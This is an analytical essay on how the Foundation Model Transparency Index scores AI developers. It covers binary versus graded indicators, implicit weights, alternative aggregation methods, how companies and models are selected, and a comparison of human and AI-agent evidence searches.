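| Evaluation that outsiders can reproduce | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

Two binary indicators rank developers in the same order as one graded indicator, but together they carry twice the weight. Suppose developer A publishes a reproducible evaluation and does not name its compute provider, while developer B names its provider but publishes no evaluation. With two binary indicators on evaluation, A leads by 2 points to 1. With one graded indicator, the same disclosures leave them tied at 1.

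The 2023 index similarly had one indicator for letting outsiders query the training data and another for giving them direct access to it. Someone with a copy of the data can also search it, so direct access largely includes query access. The critics also treated three questions about a model's limitations (whether the developer described them, whether it demonstrated them, and whether third parties could evaluate them) as levels of one question. That example is less convincing, because an outsider with access to a model can study limitations that its developer never described.

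The 2023 index often split one topic into several binary indicators. Of the 33 indicators in the model domain, 22 covered just five topics: capabilities, limitations, risks, mitigations and trustworthiness. For most of these topics, separate indicators covered description, demonstration, evaluation, reproducibility and third-party testing. The five topics made up 22% of the total score. If each topic had been a single graded indicator worth one point, they would have made up 5 of 83 points, or 6%.

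OpenAI's narrow lead over Stability AI in 2023, 48 to 47, depended on how many questions the team had asked about capabilities, risks and mitigations. OpenAI earned 12 of the 17 points on these topics and Stability AI earned 3. If each of the three topics had counted as one indicator, scored by the share of its questions that the developer satisfied, Stability AI would have had 51.8% and OpenAI 44.4% (calculated from the published totals and percentages). This merges more questions than the critics proposed, including some that are reasonably distinct.

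The 2025 edition has a single indicator for external data access, but three pairs on evaluation and reproducibility remain. Wan and colleagues report how many of the 13 companies passed each indicator:

| Topic | Disclosed an evaluation | Made it reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of mitigations | 3 | 0 |

These pairs now make little difference to the ranking. Merging each pair into a single indicator worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and rescaling the new 97-point total to 100, would change no company's score by more than 1.7 points (calculated from the published results). The order would stay the same except at the bottom, where Midjourney would move slightly ahead of xAI instead of tying with it, because xAI earned one of its 14 points for a capabilities evaluation and would get only half a point for it.

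There is also a good argument for asking both questions. Two separate indicators make it easy to see that twelve companies published capability results but only two gave outsiders the means to check them, which is one of the more important findings of the 2025 edition. A designer can publish both answers and give each half a point, which produces the same total as a graded indicator. The critics' objection is therefore about weight and can be met without giving up binary scores.

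### The scales other instruments use

Other indices often use three levels. Ranking Digital Rights, which ranks technology and telecoms companies on how they treat their users' rights, divides each indicator into smaller questions called elements. An element scores 100 for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, and the indicator's score is the average of its elements' scores. Adding an element makes the indicator more detailed without giving it more weight, which avoids the problem with the FMTI's pairs.

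Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse's *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) rates models on fourteen features, including their weights, training data and documentation. Each feature scores 1 if it is open, 0.5 if partially open and 0 if closed. The European Open Source AI Index grew out of this work and uses the same three categories. The ratings distinguish a model with open weights but undisclosed data from one that is open throughout, which a single label such as "open source" can't do.

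Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also uses three levels, "yes", "partial / gated" and "no", to compare sixteen notable open releases. The middle level combines partial releases, which give everybody some of the material, with gated releases, which may give approved people all of it. A researcher who can apply for access would probably prefer a gated release, while a member of the public might only benefit from a partial one. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, and a yes-or-no column would be enough to report that.

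The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues published in 2024, uses binary scores for a model's components and a graded score for the whole model. Scorers check whether the developer has released each component, such as the weights, training code or datasets, under a suitable open licence. The framework then sorts models into three classes, and each higher class requires everything in the one below it plus more. A drawback is that one missing component can keep a model in a lower class even if its developer has released almost everything else.

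The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, goes to the other extreme in its AI Safety Index. In the 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts gave companies letter grades from A+ to F in each of several areas. Letter grades suit that index better than they would the FMTI, because the experts judge how good a company's safety practices are. An FMTI indicator such as whether a company has disclosed the number of its processors doesn't need a dozen grades.

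### When a middle level helps

A middle level is useful when an indicator bundles several facts, developers often disclose only some of them, and partial disclosure still helps readers. The 2025 indicator for basic model properties, which gives a point only if all five listed facts are disclosed, fits this description. Scoring the share disclosed would give a developer 0.8 for disclosing four of the five. Scorers would make five decisions instead of one, but each would be easier, and the indicator would still be worth one point.

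Middle levels help most where disclosure is poor. In June 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found that many developers scored 0 or 1 out of 4 on copyrighted data, energy, risk mitigation and testing. A binary scale with a demanding criterion would have recorded nearly all of these as 0. The longer scale let the researchers distinguish a developer that had begun to disclose from one that had disclosed nothing.

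Scorers also choose a middle level when they can't decide, which is its weakness. Suppose a scorer thinks a disclosure meets the full criterion with probability *p* and should otherwise score 0. The expected squared error is 1 − *p* for a score of 1, *p* for a score of 0, and 0.25 for a score of 0.5. The half-point therefore has the smallest expected error whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75. Scorers don't do this calculation, but anyone who dislikes being badly wrong will be inclined to choose the half-point for the same reason.

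A published 0.5 could then mean either that the company disclosed half of what the indicator requires or that the scorer found the answer confusing. Agreement figures may not reveal this problem and may even improve, because two unsure scorers who both choose 0.5 agree perfectly. A better check is to count how often scorers give 0.5 on questions with no natural halfway point, such as whether the company named its compute provider, because any 0.5 on those questions indicates a problem.

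A proposal by Lambert and colleagues in the EleutherAI critique would blur these meanings further by showing disagreement between scorers in the results, either as error bars or as a lower score on the indicator. Error bars are a good idea, but lowering the score would penalise a company for a disagreement that the index's own unclear wording may have caused. An index can record doubt separately by having scorers mark any decision they are unsure of and publishing the mark next to the score.

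Written anchors, which are short descriptions of what earns each level, reduce the temptation to hide in the middle. The scoring guide for the draft AI Act study, *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, has examples of both strong and weak ones. For data sources, a developer earns one point for each of four things:

- a very general description, such as "Internet data";
- a description of the stages of training involved;
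- the sizes of the different sources;
- specific sources, such as Wikipedia or Reddit.

A scorer can check these items one at a time, and two scorers who disagree can find the exact item they disagree on. For data governance, by contrast, the guide gives 0 for no discussion, 1 for a vague mention, and "2-3 points" for some grounded discussion or specific protocols, with no rule for choosing between 2 and 3.

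Adding up points loses information even when the anchors are good. Four yes-or-no items produce sixteen possible combinations but only five totals, and a score of 2 could come from any of six pairs. An index that uses this kind of scale should publish the score for each item as well as the total.

Graded scales also change companies' incentives. The phrase "Internet data" gives a reader almost no information, yet it earns a quarter of the available points for data sources. A developer that earned one point out of four on all twelve requirements would score 25%, which is more than AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each got in that study. If partial credit is this easy to get, a company can take it and disclose nothing more. A binary indicator gives no credit until the company meets the whole criterion, so Meta would gain a full point by adding the number of its chips. However, a binary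 indicator also gives no credit for detail beyond the criterion, so AI21 Labs could replace exact counts with a rounded total and lose nothing.

For an index like the FMTI, a mix of binary and graded scores is probably the most sensible design. Indicators that cover one fact can stay binary. Those that cover several can be scored by the share disclosed, using a list of the facts required and giving no credit for any disclosed too vaguely to be useful. A hardware indicator might score 0 if a developer discloses neither the type nor the amount of hardware, 0.5 if it discloses one of them, and 1 if it discloses both. GPU-hours would count as an amount, and each type would need its own figure. Meta's 2025 answer would then score 1, because it gives a total for the one type of chip it names. AI21 Labs' answer would score 0.5 until it gave separate figures for its A100s and H100s.

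## Weighting and combining the indicators

Turning 100 scored indicators into one number requires deciding how much each indicator counts (weighting) and how to combine the scores (aggregation). The FMTI team counts every indicator equally and adds them up. The standard manual on these choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote for indices that compare and rank countries. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues later reviewed methods for weighting, aggregation and robustness testing. Several established alternatives to a plain sum exist, but some are poorly suited to 13 companies and yes-or-no answers.

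### The weights inside an unweighted sum

Let *x*₁ be a company's score on the first indicator (0 or 1), *x*₂ its score on the second, and so on. Its total is

*S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀₀

Grouping the same 100 terms by domain gives

*S* = 34*U* + 30*M* + 36*D*

where *U*, *M* and *D* are the shares of the upstream, model and downstream points that the company earned. Anthropic earned 3 of 34, 17 of 30 and 26 of 36, which add up to 46.

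The second formula shows the implicit weights. Upstream disclosure makes up 34% of the total because the team wrote 34 upstream indicators. Similarly, within a domain, compute counts almost twice as much as data properties because it has nine indicators and data properties has five.

Splitting or merging indicators therefore changes the weights, even when the designers only want clearer questions. The 2025 redesign did this to several topics (counted from the two published lists):

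| Topic | Points in 2023 and 2024 | Points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7 | 9 |
| Input types, output types, size, components and architecture | 5 | 1 |
| Risks, limitations and trustworthiness | 12 | 5 |
| Accountability, such as whistleblower protection | 0 | 3 |

The team had good reasons to merge overlapping questions about risk, but merging them also cut the topic's weight by more than half. A designer can merge five indicators without changing the topic's weight by making the combined indicator worth five points.

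A topic's influence on the ranking depends on how much companies' scores on it differ, so it may not match the topic's weight. Upstream is worth two points fewer than downstream, but Wan and colleagues report a larger standard deviation for upstream scores (9.9 points against 8.8). IBM scored 81 points more than xAI, with 33 of those points from upstream, 23 from model and 25 from downstream (calculated from the published results).

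### Three points for weights and training data

The best-known objection to the implicit weights comes from the EleutherAI critics, who complain that access to model weights and training data earned only three points, one for full access to the model and two for access to the data. They consider this access fundamental because outsiders can't verify many of a developer's claims without it. A developer could withhold all of it and still score 97.

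The index's makers replied that a developer that releases its model's weights scores on six indicators: full access, black-box access (being able to query the model), an access protocol, a versioning protocol, a change log and a deprecation policy. The critics checked the scores and found that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps closed, had earned five of the six, so only one point depended on releasing the weights.

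They also objected that GPT-4 had received five of the ten points available for methods and model basics, although in their view OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made the model. Some of the ten indicators were easy to satisfy without revealing much, such as the types of input and output or the existence of a central document like a model card. Each of these counted as much as the model's size or architecture. The critics thought GPT-4 would have scored 0 in total instead of 48 on an index designed for researchers.

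That goes too far for an index with a broader purpose. A file of weights contains no information about what data workers earned, how much electricity training used or how many people use the product. Open developers also did better in 2023 than the three points alone would explain. They earned 53% of the upstream points on average, compared with 9% for closed developers, according to *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Most of that advantage must have come from what they documented, since releasing the files earned so few points directly.

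The critics' case is stronger on training data. Anyone who has the full dataset can measure its size and look for personal information in it, and can often trace its sources and licences. Under the 2023 indicators, releasing the data earned two points, while statements about its size, sources, copyright status, licences and personal information could earn five. A developer that released the data still had to disclose each of those facts explicitly to earn the five points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* defends that rule as a way to make scores reproducible, which is reasonable, but it meant that a developer that only described its data could outscore one that only released it.

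The critique also argues more generally that the scores reflect the designers' choice of questions, because by its count, common elements of machine learning research come up anywhere from once to six or seven times in the index. It suggests that the round numbers (100 indicators and ten developers) were chosen partly for presentation. It estimates that a model whose makers concentrated on releasing data, weights and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30%.

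### The team's own account

The FMTI team has published little about why every indicator counts the same. The team acknowledges in the background section of the 2023 paper that the designers of any index must make simplifying decisions about weights, and later promises to discuss the shortcomings of its own weighting under limitations. But the limitations section covers binary scoring, generous scoring, gaming and other problems, and doesn't discuss weights, even in the 2025 journal version. The 2024 paper's limitations section doesn't discuss them either, and the main text of the 2025 paper has no limitations section.

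In the 2023 paper, the team expects companies with larger legal teams or more documentation staff to score better, because many indicators match the work those people already do. Giving every indicator equal points makes this worse, because a company that wants a higher total will start with the easiest points. Stating that it owns its computing cluster earns as much as measuring the mix of languages in trillions of words of text.

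Equal weights are still defensible because anyone can check a total by counting, and the team can't adjust the weights after seeing who benefits. People who disagree about whether energy use matters more than risk evaluation can at least agree on what the total means. But equal weighting isn't neutral, because it gives the most influence to the topics that the designers split into the most indicators.

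In 2024, several companies asked the team to mark certain indicators "Not Applicable" because of their business models, which would in effect have changed the weights. The team replied that binary scoring didn't allow it. Suppose a company satisfies 60 of the 100 indicators and another 10 don't apply to it. Counting the 10 as failures gives 60, counting them as passes gives 70, and leaving them out gives 60/90, or 66.7%. Leaving them out makes each remaining indicator worth 1.11 points for that company, compared with 1 point for a company scored on all 100. It would also let a company raise its score by persuading the team that an indicator it had failed did not apply.

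### Other ways to set the weights

The simplest alternative is to give each group of indicators the same weight. If there are *K* groups and a company earns a share *p* of the points in each, its score is

*S* = (100 / *K*) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)

In 2025, AI21 Labs earned two of the nine compute points and none of the five data properties points. Alibaba earned one point in each group. Adding the points gives both companies a total of two. Averaging the group percentages puts Alibaba ahead, 15.6% to 11.1%, because each point is worth more in the smaller group.

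Wan and colleagues already publish something close to this. The last row of their chart of 15 larger groups averages each company's percentages across the groups. Anthropic's average is 52%, but it earned 48% of the points in those groups because it did badly in the largest one, data acquisition.

Giving each subdomain equal weight replaces one arbitrary count with another. Wan and colleagues list 19 subdomains in their text but give the number as 18 in a caption. With 19, each subdomain would be worth 5.3 points. The organisation chart, one of two indicators in its subdomain, would be worth 2.6, and each of the 12 data acquisition indicators would be worth 0.44. It's hard to see why an organisation chart should count six times as much as the sources of licensed data. A plain sum has the underrated advantage of not depending on how the designers group the indicators.

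**Points from a panel.** A team can instead ask experts or other interested people to divide 100 points among the topics, then average their answers. The score is

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

where the *w*s are the panel's weights and add up to 100. As an illustration, here are three imaginary panellists and the scores that their weights would give two companies:

| Panellist | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Anthropic | Meta |
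|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data researcher | 60 | 25 | 15 | 30.3 | 27.4 |
| Business customer | 20 | 40 | 40 | 53.3 | 33.5 |
| Regulator | 40 | 25 | 35 | 43.0 | 29.9 |
| Average of the three | 40 | 30 | 30 | 42.2 | 30.2 |

This is the most honest method because somebody has to defend the weights as a judgement about what matters. The EleutherAI critics could also argue for the weights they want. If the indicator for open model weights counted for 10 points and the other 99 indicators shared the remaining 90, DeepSeek would score 38.2 and OpenAI 31.8, reversing their order.

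Panellists disagree seriously about the weights, and the average hides this. Anthropic's score ranges from 30 to 53 depending on whose weights are used, so whoever selects the panel largely decides the result. Panellists may also give extra points to a topic because companies currently do badly on it, which confuses urgency with importance. A panel that includes developers has a conflict of interest. A team that uses this method should finalise the weights before scoring and publish each panellist's allocation.

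**Weights from the data.** Principal components analysis is a statistical method that finds the weighted sum with the most variation across companies. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the indicator scores, rescaled to have the same average and spread, it chooses weights to maximise the variance of

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. Indicators that rise and fall together get large weights.

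Three indicators from 2025 show why that is a problem. Only IBM and Writer disclosed their energy use, and only they disclosed their water use, so those two indicators have a correlation of 1. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published a risk evaluation, and that indicator has a correlation of 0.18 with each of the other two. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights are 43% for energy, 43% for water and 14% for risk evaluation (calculated from the published results).

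Equal weights would give energy and water two thirds of the total, which is arguably too much for two closely related indicators. Principal components analysis raises their combined share to 86%, because it gives more weight to correlated indicators. It also can't weight an indicator on which every company has the same score, so train-test overlap, which no company disclosed, would drop out of the index.

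The method makes more sense for countries, because there may be over a hundred of them and statistics such as income and life expectancy vary continuously. With 13 companies and 100 indicators, one company's change of policy could shift many of the weights. Designers can still use the method to find indicators that overlap, but they shouldn't use it to decide what matters.

**"Benefit of the doubt".** Another method lets each company have the weights that suit it best. The score is the largest value of

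*aU* + *bM* + *cD*

that any non-negative weights *a*, *b* and *c* can produce for the company, provided that the same weights give no company more than 1. The attraction is that a company can't blame a low score on the weights.

Because IBM had the highest score in all three domains in 2025, every other company's best choice is to put all the weight on the domain where it comes closest to IBM. Mistral earned 12 downstream points to IBM's 33, so its score would be 36%, twice its actual total of 18. Its zero for upstream would not lower its score. Anthropic would score 26/33, or 79%.

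Designers can limit this by setting a minimum weight for each domain. If each domain had to carry at least 20% of the weight, with domain scores measured relative to IBM's, Mistral would score 26%. Even then, the method is a poor choice for a transparency index. It may be fair to let countries choose different priorities for public spending, but a company that discloses nothing about its training data shouldn't be able to give that subject less weight.

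### Compensability and the geometric mean

All of these methods add up scores, so a high score on one topic can make up for a low score on another, which the literature on composite indices calls compensability. Anthropic earned all five points for its acceptable use policy and none of the five for data properties. Its total would be the same if it had earned two for the policy and three for data properties, but the two results would be very different for a reader who wants to know about the data.

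Changing the weights only changes the rate of exchange. To limit the exchange itself, designers need another way of combining the scores. One option is the geometric mean of the three domain shares:

*G* = (*U* × *M* × *D*)^(1/3)

Because the shares are multiplied, a very low one pulls the result down sharply. Another option is to use only the lowest share. The table applies both methods to six companies, using domain points calculated from the published group percentages and totals.

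| Developer | Upstream (of 34) | Model (of 30) | Downstream (of 36) | Total | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34 | 28 | 33 | 95 | 94.9% | 91.7% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 17 | 26 | 46 | 33.1% | 8.8% |
| Meta | 7 | 12 | 12 | 31 | 30.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 10.3% | 2.9% |

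IBM's result hardly changes because its disclosure is similar across domains. Anthropic leads Meta by 15 points on the total but by only 3 on the geometric mean, and it falls behind Meta if only the lowest domain counts.

The geometric mean also changes what a company gains from its next disclosure. One more upstream point would raise Anthropic's geometric mean by 3.3 percentage points, while one more downstream point would raise it by 0.4. Either would add one point to the summed score. The best argument for a geometric mean is that it gives companies a reason to disclose where they have disclosed least. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

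Zeros are a serious problem for the geometric mean. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, so they would score zero even if they earned every model and downstream point. A company that disclosed nothing would get the same score. The method also can't rank the two against each other, although Mistral earned four more points than Midjourney.

The geometric mean also gives far too much weight to the first upstream point. xAI moves above Mistral because of a single point, for disclosing that it runs its own computing cluster. If Mistral named its compute provider, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 12.5%. The formula is meant to stop companies from relying on easy disclosures, but it would greatly reward one of the easiest.

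Designers sometimes replace zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they choose. Mistral scores 9.9% if its zero counts as half a point and 2.7% if it counts as a hundredth of a point, with no evidence for choosing one value over the other.

A geometric mean gives more companies a score of zero when the groups are smaller. In the chart of 15 groups, 11 of the 13 companies have at least one zero, so only IBM and Writer would have a geometric mean above zero. With individual indicators, even IBM would score zero, since it missed five. Using large domains avoids most of the zeros but lets companies offset low scores in one part of a domain with high scores in another. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 data acquisition points and none for data properties, and a geometric mean of the three domains treats those points as interchangeable.

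The result also depends on where the designers draw the boundaries between domains. In 2025 the team moved several indicators on releases and updates from the downstream domain to the model domain. Midjourney earned all five of its model points for its release practices, so it would have scored zero in two domains if those indicators had stayed downstream.

A minimum for each domain works better as a condition than as a score. The index could keep its sum but require companies to earn, say, a third of the points in every domain to qualify for the top band. Anthropic would miss the upstream threshold by a wide margin. Mistral would miss it too, but would keep its 18 points and its place ahead of Midjourney. The threshold is arbitrary, and companies just below it will complain, but readers can understand the rule without doing any calculations.

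### A profile instead of a total

The other way to deal with compensability is to publish three domain percentages for each company without a total. Anthropic would appear as 9% upstream, 57% model and 72% downstream, and Meta as 21%, 40% and 33%.

The profile is most useful to a researcher who studies training data. Anthropic's total is well above Meta's, but Meta disclosed more than twice as much about what went into its model. A company choosing a supplier may care mainly about safeguards, usage policies and how the developer handles incidents, and can use the downstream score, which isn't lowered by missing upstream disclosures. Policymakers can use the profile to see where voluntary disclosure has failed and a legal requirement might help.

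Without a total score, journalists and casual readers often have no simple ranking. Meta leads Anthropic in one domain and trails in two, so the three domain percentages don't show which company is more transparent overall. Leaving that question open may be correct, but it makes a weaker headline. When one company leads in every domain, as IBM does, the three percentages are more convincing than a total because no choice of domain weights could put another company first.

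The EleutherAI critics argued that a single average reduces a complicated picture to a leaderboard and encourages companies to game it. A profile of separate domain scores would stop a company from hiding a zero for upstream behind its policy scores, but would make it easier for the company to advertise its best domain and ignore the rest. The index would also lose some influence, because it relies on comparisons between companies to put pressure on those that disclose little.

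Three domains may also be too few. The upstream domain includes both compute and data, and DeepSeek earned 44% of the compute points but only 17% of the data acquisition points. The 15-group chart separates them, but it contains 195 percentages, 15 for each of 13 companies, and few readers will study that many.

The FMTI team already publishes results by domain and by group next to the total, and in the 2023 paper it presents this as a guard against oversimplifying. The main weakness is that the total gets nearly all the attention. It would be better to print the three domain percentages beside every total, including in the ranking, and to state how many points each topic carries. The team could also let readers set their own weights, as the OECD does on the website for its Better Life Index, which compares countries on topics such as housing and health. The FMTI's published scores for each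 indicator are enough to build the same kind of tool, so a data researcher could give upstream 60 points and see the resulting ranking.

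## Selecting the model and gathering the evidence

Before scoring disclosures, an index team has to decide which companies to include, which of their models to examine, when to stop collecting evidence and whose statements to count. These choices can matter as much as the indicators. In 2025, companies that wrote their own evidence files averaged more than twice the score of companies whose files the team wrote.

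### Which companies

The UK's competition authority counted about 160 foundation models from more than 50 organisations in 2023. Stanford CRFM scored ten developers that year and didn't need their consent, because it used only public information. In 2024 it began asking companies to write reports, which they could refuse to do. Of the 19 companies it contacted that year, 14 agreed (74%). Cohere and Inflection, which it had scored in 2023, declined. In 2025 only 7 of 23 agreed (30%), and all seven had taken part in 2024.

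Of the companies that declined to take part in 2025, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. Wan and colleagues count ten companies that did not take part but name only nine.

Microsoft declined to submit a report and got no score, while xAI also submitted no report but was scored and came joint last. If a company can avoid a low score by refusing, the companies that disclose least have the most reason to refuse. The team reduced this problem by scoring six companies that submitted no report, but it chose them after it knew who had volunteered. It would be better to choose the companies before knowing who will volunteer and then score all of them, though each extra company takes the team weeks of searching.

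### Which model

In 2023 the team chose the flagship model it judged most prominent or capable from each company. Since 2024, participating companies have chosen their own, under guidance to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. The guidance doesn't rank these factors, so a company could pick a model that is easy to document. In 2024 Microsoft chose Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters. Mistral chose Mistral 7B, although it had already released the larger and more capable Mixtral 8x7B.

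BLOOMZ shows how much the choice of model can matter. The BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions and called the result BLOOMZ. Researchers had documented BLOOM's environmental impact unusually well, including emissions from making the hardware and running it idle. But Stanford CRFM scored BLOOMZ and gave it 0 for energy, carbon and broader environmental impact, noting that nobody had disclosed the additional impact of the fine-tuning. Hugging Face finished on 53 points, one behind Meta, so those three indicators could have put it first if the team had scored BLOOM and the other scores had stayed the same.

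The team was more lenient with IBM in 2025, when it accepted training compute and safety results for Granite 3.0 8B, a predecessor of IBM's flagship model. An index needs a written rule for such cases. A reasonable rule would accept figures for an earlier model if the developer explains how the two models are related and what the later training added.

Mistral's score fell from 55 points to 18 when its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one, and it lost all 15 of its upstream points. The indicators also changed, and the team wrote Mistral's file in 2025, so it isn't possible to say how much of the fall the switch caused. Scoring a closed flagship can also leave out a company's more open work. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but its score covers only o3.

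### Which dates and sources

The 2023 edition had a single closing date, 15 September 2023, which also applied to companies that contested their scores. In 2025, companies chose their flagship models as of May but could add disclosures in August and September. A strict closing date makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it prevents the new disclosures that the index is meant to encourage.

A model can also be out of date by the time its score appears. The FMTI published its final 2025 scores in December. That same month, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, all successors to models the FMTI had just scored.

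The FMTI accepts only statements from the developer. In 2023 the developer had to disclose the information in its documentation or point explicitly to a document that did. News reports don't count, because the company may not have confirmed them. For example, journalists have reported many deals to license training data, but those reports earned the companies no points. This is the right rule for an index of disclosure, since the public can learn something from a leak without the company becoming more transparent.

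*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* raises the question, in a footnote, of whether information counts as transparent if people can find it only through a long, systematic search. A binary score gives the same credit for a figure on the first page of a model card as for one in an appendix. The index could at least record where the scorer found each piece of information.

### The 2023 search

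The team followed these steps for each developer:

1. Compile a starting list of documents, such as technical reports, model cards and terms of service.
2. Search those documents for the keywords assigned to each indicator.
3. Search Google for the model's name and each keyword, restricted to the developer's website, and read the first ten results. For GPT-4's energy use, the searches were "gpt-4 energy" and "gpt-4 efficien".
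4. Use a private browser window, so that earlier searches do not affect the results.
5. Stop when one piece of evidence fully justifies a score, which is usually a 1.
6. Record the source and the reason for the score, with a link to an archived copy.
7. If these steps reveal nothing about how the developer distributes the model, try the product itself or its documentation.

The starting lists ranged from three documents each for Amazon and Meta to 16 for OpenAI (counted from the published lists). Meta scored highest and Amazon lowest, so a short list didn't necessarily mean a low score.

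Restricting the search to certain web pages was a bigger weakness. The search covered only the pages about Titan models for Amazon and only the company's main AI site for Google, although six of the seven documents on Google's starting list were on other sites. A relevant page could therefore be missing from both the list and the search results. Amazon and Google could still point out missed evidence when they saw their draft scores.

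The search also supports a score of 1 much better than a score of 0. A single document can prove that a company disclosed something, but a 0 is reliable only if the search was thorough.

### From searching to asking

The team switched to company reports in 2024 for several reasons. Searchers could miss information, and what they found often related only indirectly to the indicator, which made scoring more subjective. Searching was also expensive and gave companies no chance to disclose anything new. The team assumed that companies know their own models best and want a good score, so their reports should be complete.

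| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the flagship | Team | Company | Company for the seven volunteers, team for the other six |
| Who gathered the evidence | Team | Company | Seven companies; team and an AI agent for the other six |
| Could new disclosures count? | No | Yes | Yes |

Because of the 2025 mixture, the team ranked companies on two kinds of evidence. Language also complicated the search. A Chinese-speaking team member did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the two companies' downstream disclosures may still have been harder to find with English searches.

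### How much the evidence affects the score

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1 points and the other six averaged 25.0 (calculated from the published scores). Much of this gap comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Without them, the average for company-written reports falls to 36.5. Anthropic, whose report the team wrote, scored higher than four of the seven companies that wrote their own.

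The gap was widest for upstream disclosures:

| Domain | Average, developer-prepared | Average, team-prepared | Indicators on which only developer-prepared reports earned a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | 14.0 | 3.5 | 20 (59%) |
| Model (30) | 17.1 | 9.8 | 5 (17%) |
| Downstream (36) | 23.0 | 11.7 | 8 (22%) |

The averages and counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and domain means. Wan and colleagues write that companies that didn't prepare their own reports scored on 25% of upstream, 57% of model and 51% of downstream indicators. That can't be right, because it would give those companies an average total of 44, which doesn't match the published scores. The percentages fit those scores exactly if they are one group's points as a share of the other's, with reports prepared by the team earning 25% as many upstream points as reports prepared by developers.

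Because IBM earned every upstream point, the 59% figure is only the share of upstream indicators on which all six team-prepared reports scored 0. Across the three domains, 6 of the 33 indicators in the last column depend on IBM alone.

The gap may exist because companies can disclose facts that no outsider could find, such as their organisation charts, or because companies that agree to write a report are more open to begin with.

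To distinguish between these explanations, Wan and colleagues compared scores on six indicators that depend on something inherently public: open weights, code access, the change log, the terms of use, documentation for responsible use, and intermediate tokens (the reasoning text that some models produce before they answer). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. If missing evidence were the whole explanation, the two groups should have scored about the same, so the gap suggests that the companies themselves differ.

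All 13 companies earned the points for the change log and the terms of use, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. On the other four indicators, the team-prepared group averaged 1.5 points, 58% of the other group's 2.6. The equivalent figure for the whole index is not much lower, at 46%.

But most of the difference comes from two indicators, intermediate tokens and responsible-use documentation, on which a company's own report could still have helped by directing the scorer to the right page or explaining how the product works. The volunteers earned all 14 available points on these indicators, and the others earned 7 of 12 (calculated from the published results). The groups were closer on the release of weights and training code, which a scorer is unlikely to overlook. The volunteers earned 4 of 14 points on those two indicators, and the others earned 2 of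 12. With so few indicators and companies, the comparison can't show how much of the overall gap comes from differences in the evidence and how much from differences between the companies.

Comparing the same companies over time also leaves it unclear whether companies score higher when they write their own reports. Seven companies wrote their own in both 2024 and 2025, and their scores fell by an average of 1.9 points. Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing theirs, and their scores fell by 5 and 37 points (calculated from the published scores). These larger drops are consistent with an effect, but there are only two such companies, Mistral also changed its flagship model, and Anthropic worked closely with the team after seeing its draft.

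The best evidence that reports have a real effect is from 2024, when information that companies disclosed for the first time raised the average score by 14.2 points. The team could test this more cleanly by searching for public evidence on the volunteers too, before opening their reports, and scoring both files. The difference between the scores would show what each report added for the same company and model.

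### An AI agent as searcher

This kind of search would take much less work if software could do it. In 2025 the team built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and ran it on the six companies that had not written reports. For each indicator, the agent received the definition, the notes and the sample answer. It could make up to ten web searches on the company's official sites and read PDF documents in full. It then returned a score of 0 or 1, its confidence, the evidence it found, what was missing and a justification.

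The team ran its own search in parallel, and its members then judged whether they or the agent had found more relevant information on each indicator. They added useful findings from both searches to the final files but did not use the agent's scores.

| Company | Indicators where people found more | Indicators where the agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 13 |
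| DeepSeek | 9 | 11 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral | 6 | 17 |
| xAI | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 8 | 13 |

The agent's advantage was almost entirely on downstream indicators, where it found more information on an average of 8.7 and missed information on 2.7. On upstream indicators, it found more on only 0.5 and missed information on 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because finding upstream facts usually requires reading a few long documents closely, while downstream facts are scattered across many pages.

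People's mistakes were mostly oversights. The agent also overlooked information, but it returned irrelevant material that looked relevant too, and its long answers left more room for this. Rejecting this material often took expert knowledge, so people still had to review everything the agent found.

These results don't show how many points the agent added, because extra information on an indicator may not meet its criterion. The judges also belonged to the team whose work they were comparing with the agent's. Using an Anthropic model to search for Anthropic's disclosures created a possible conflict of interest, though the agent's 13 extra findings for Anthropic equaled its average.

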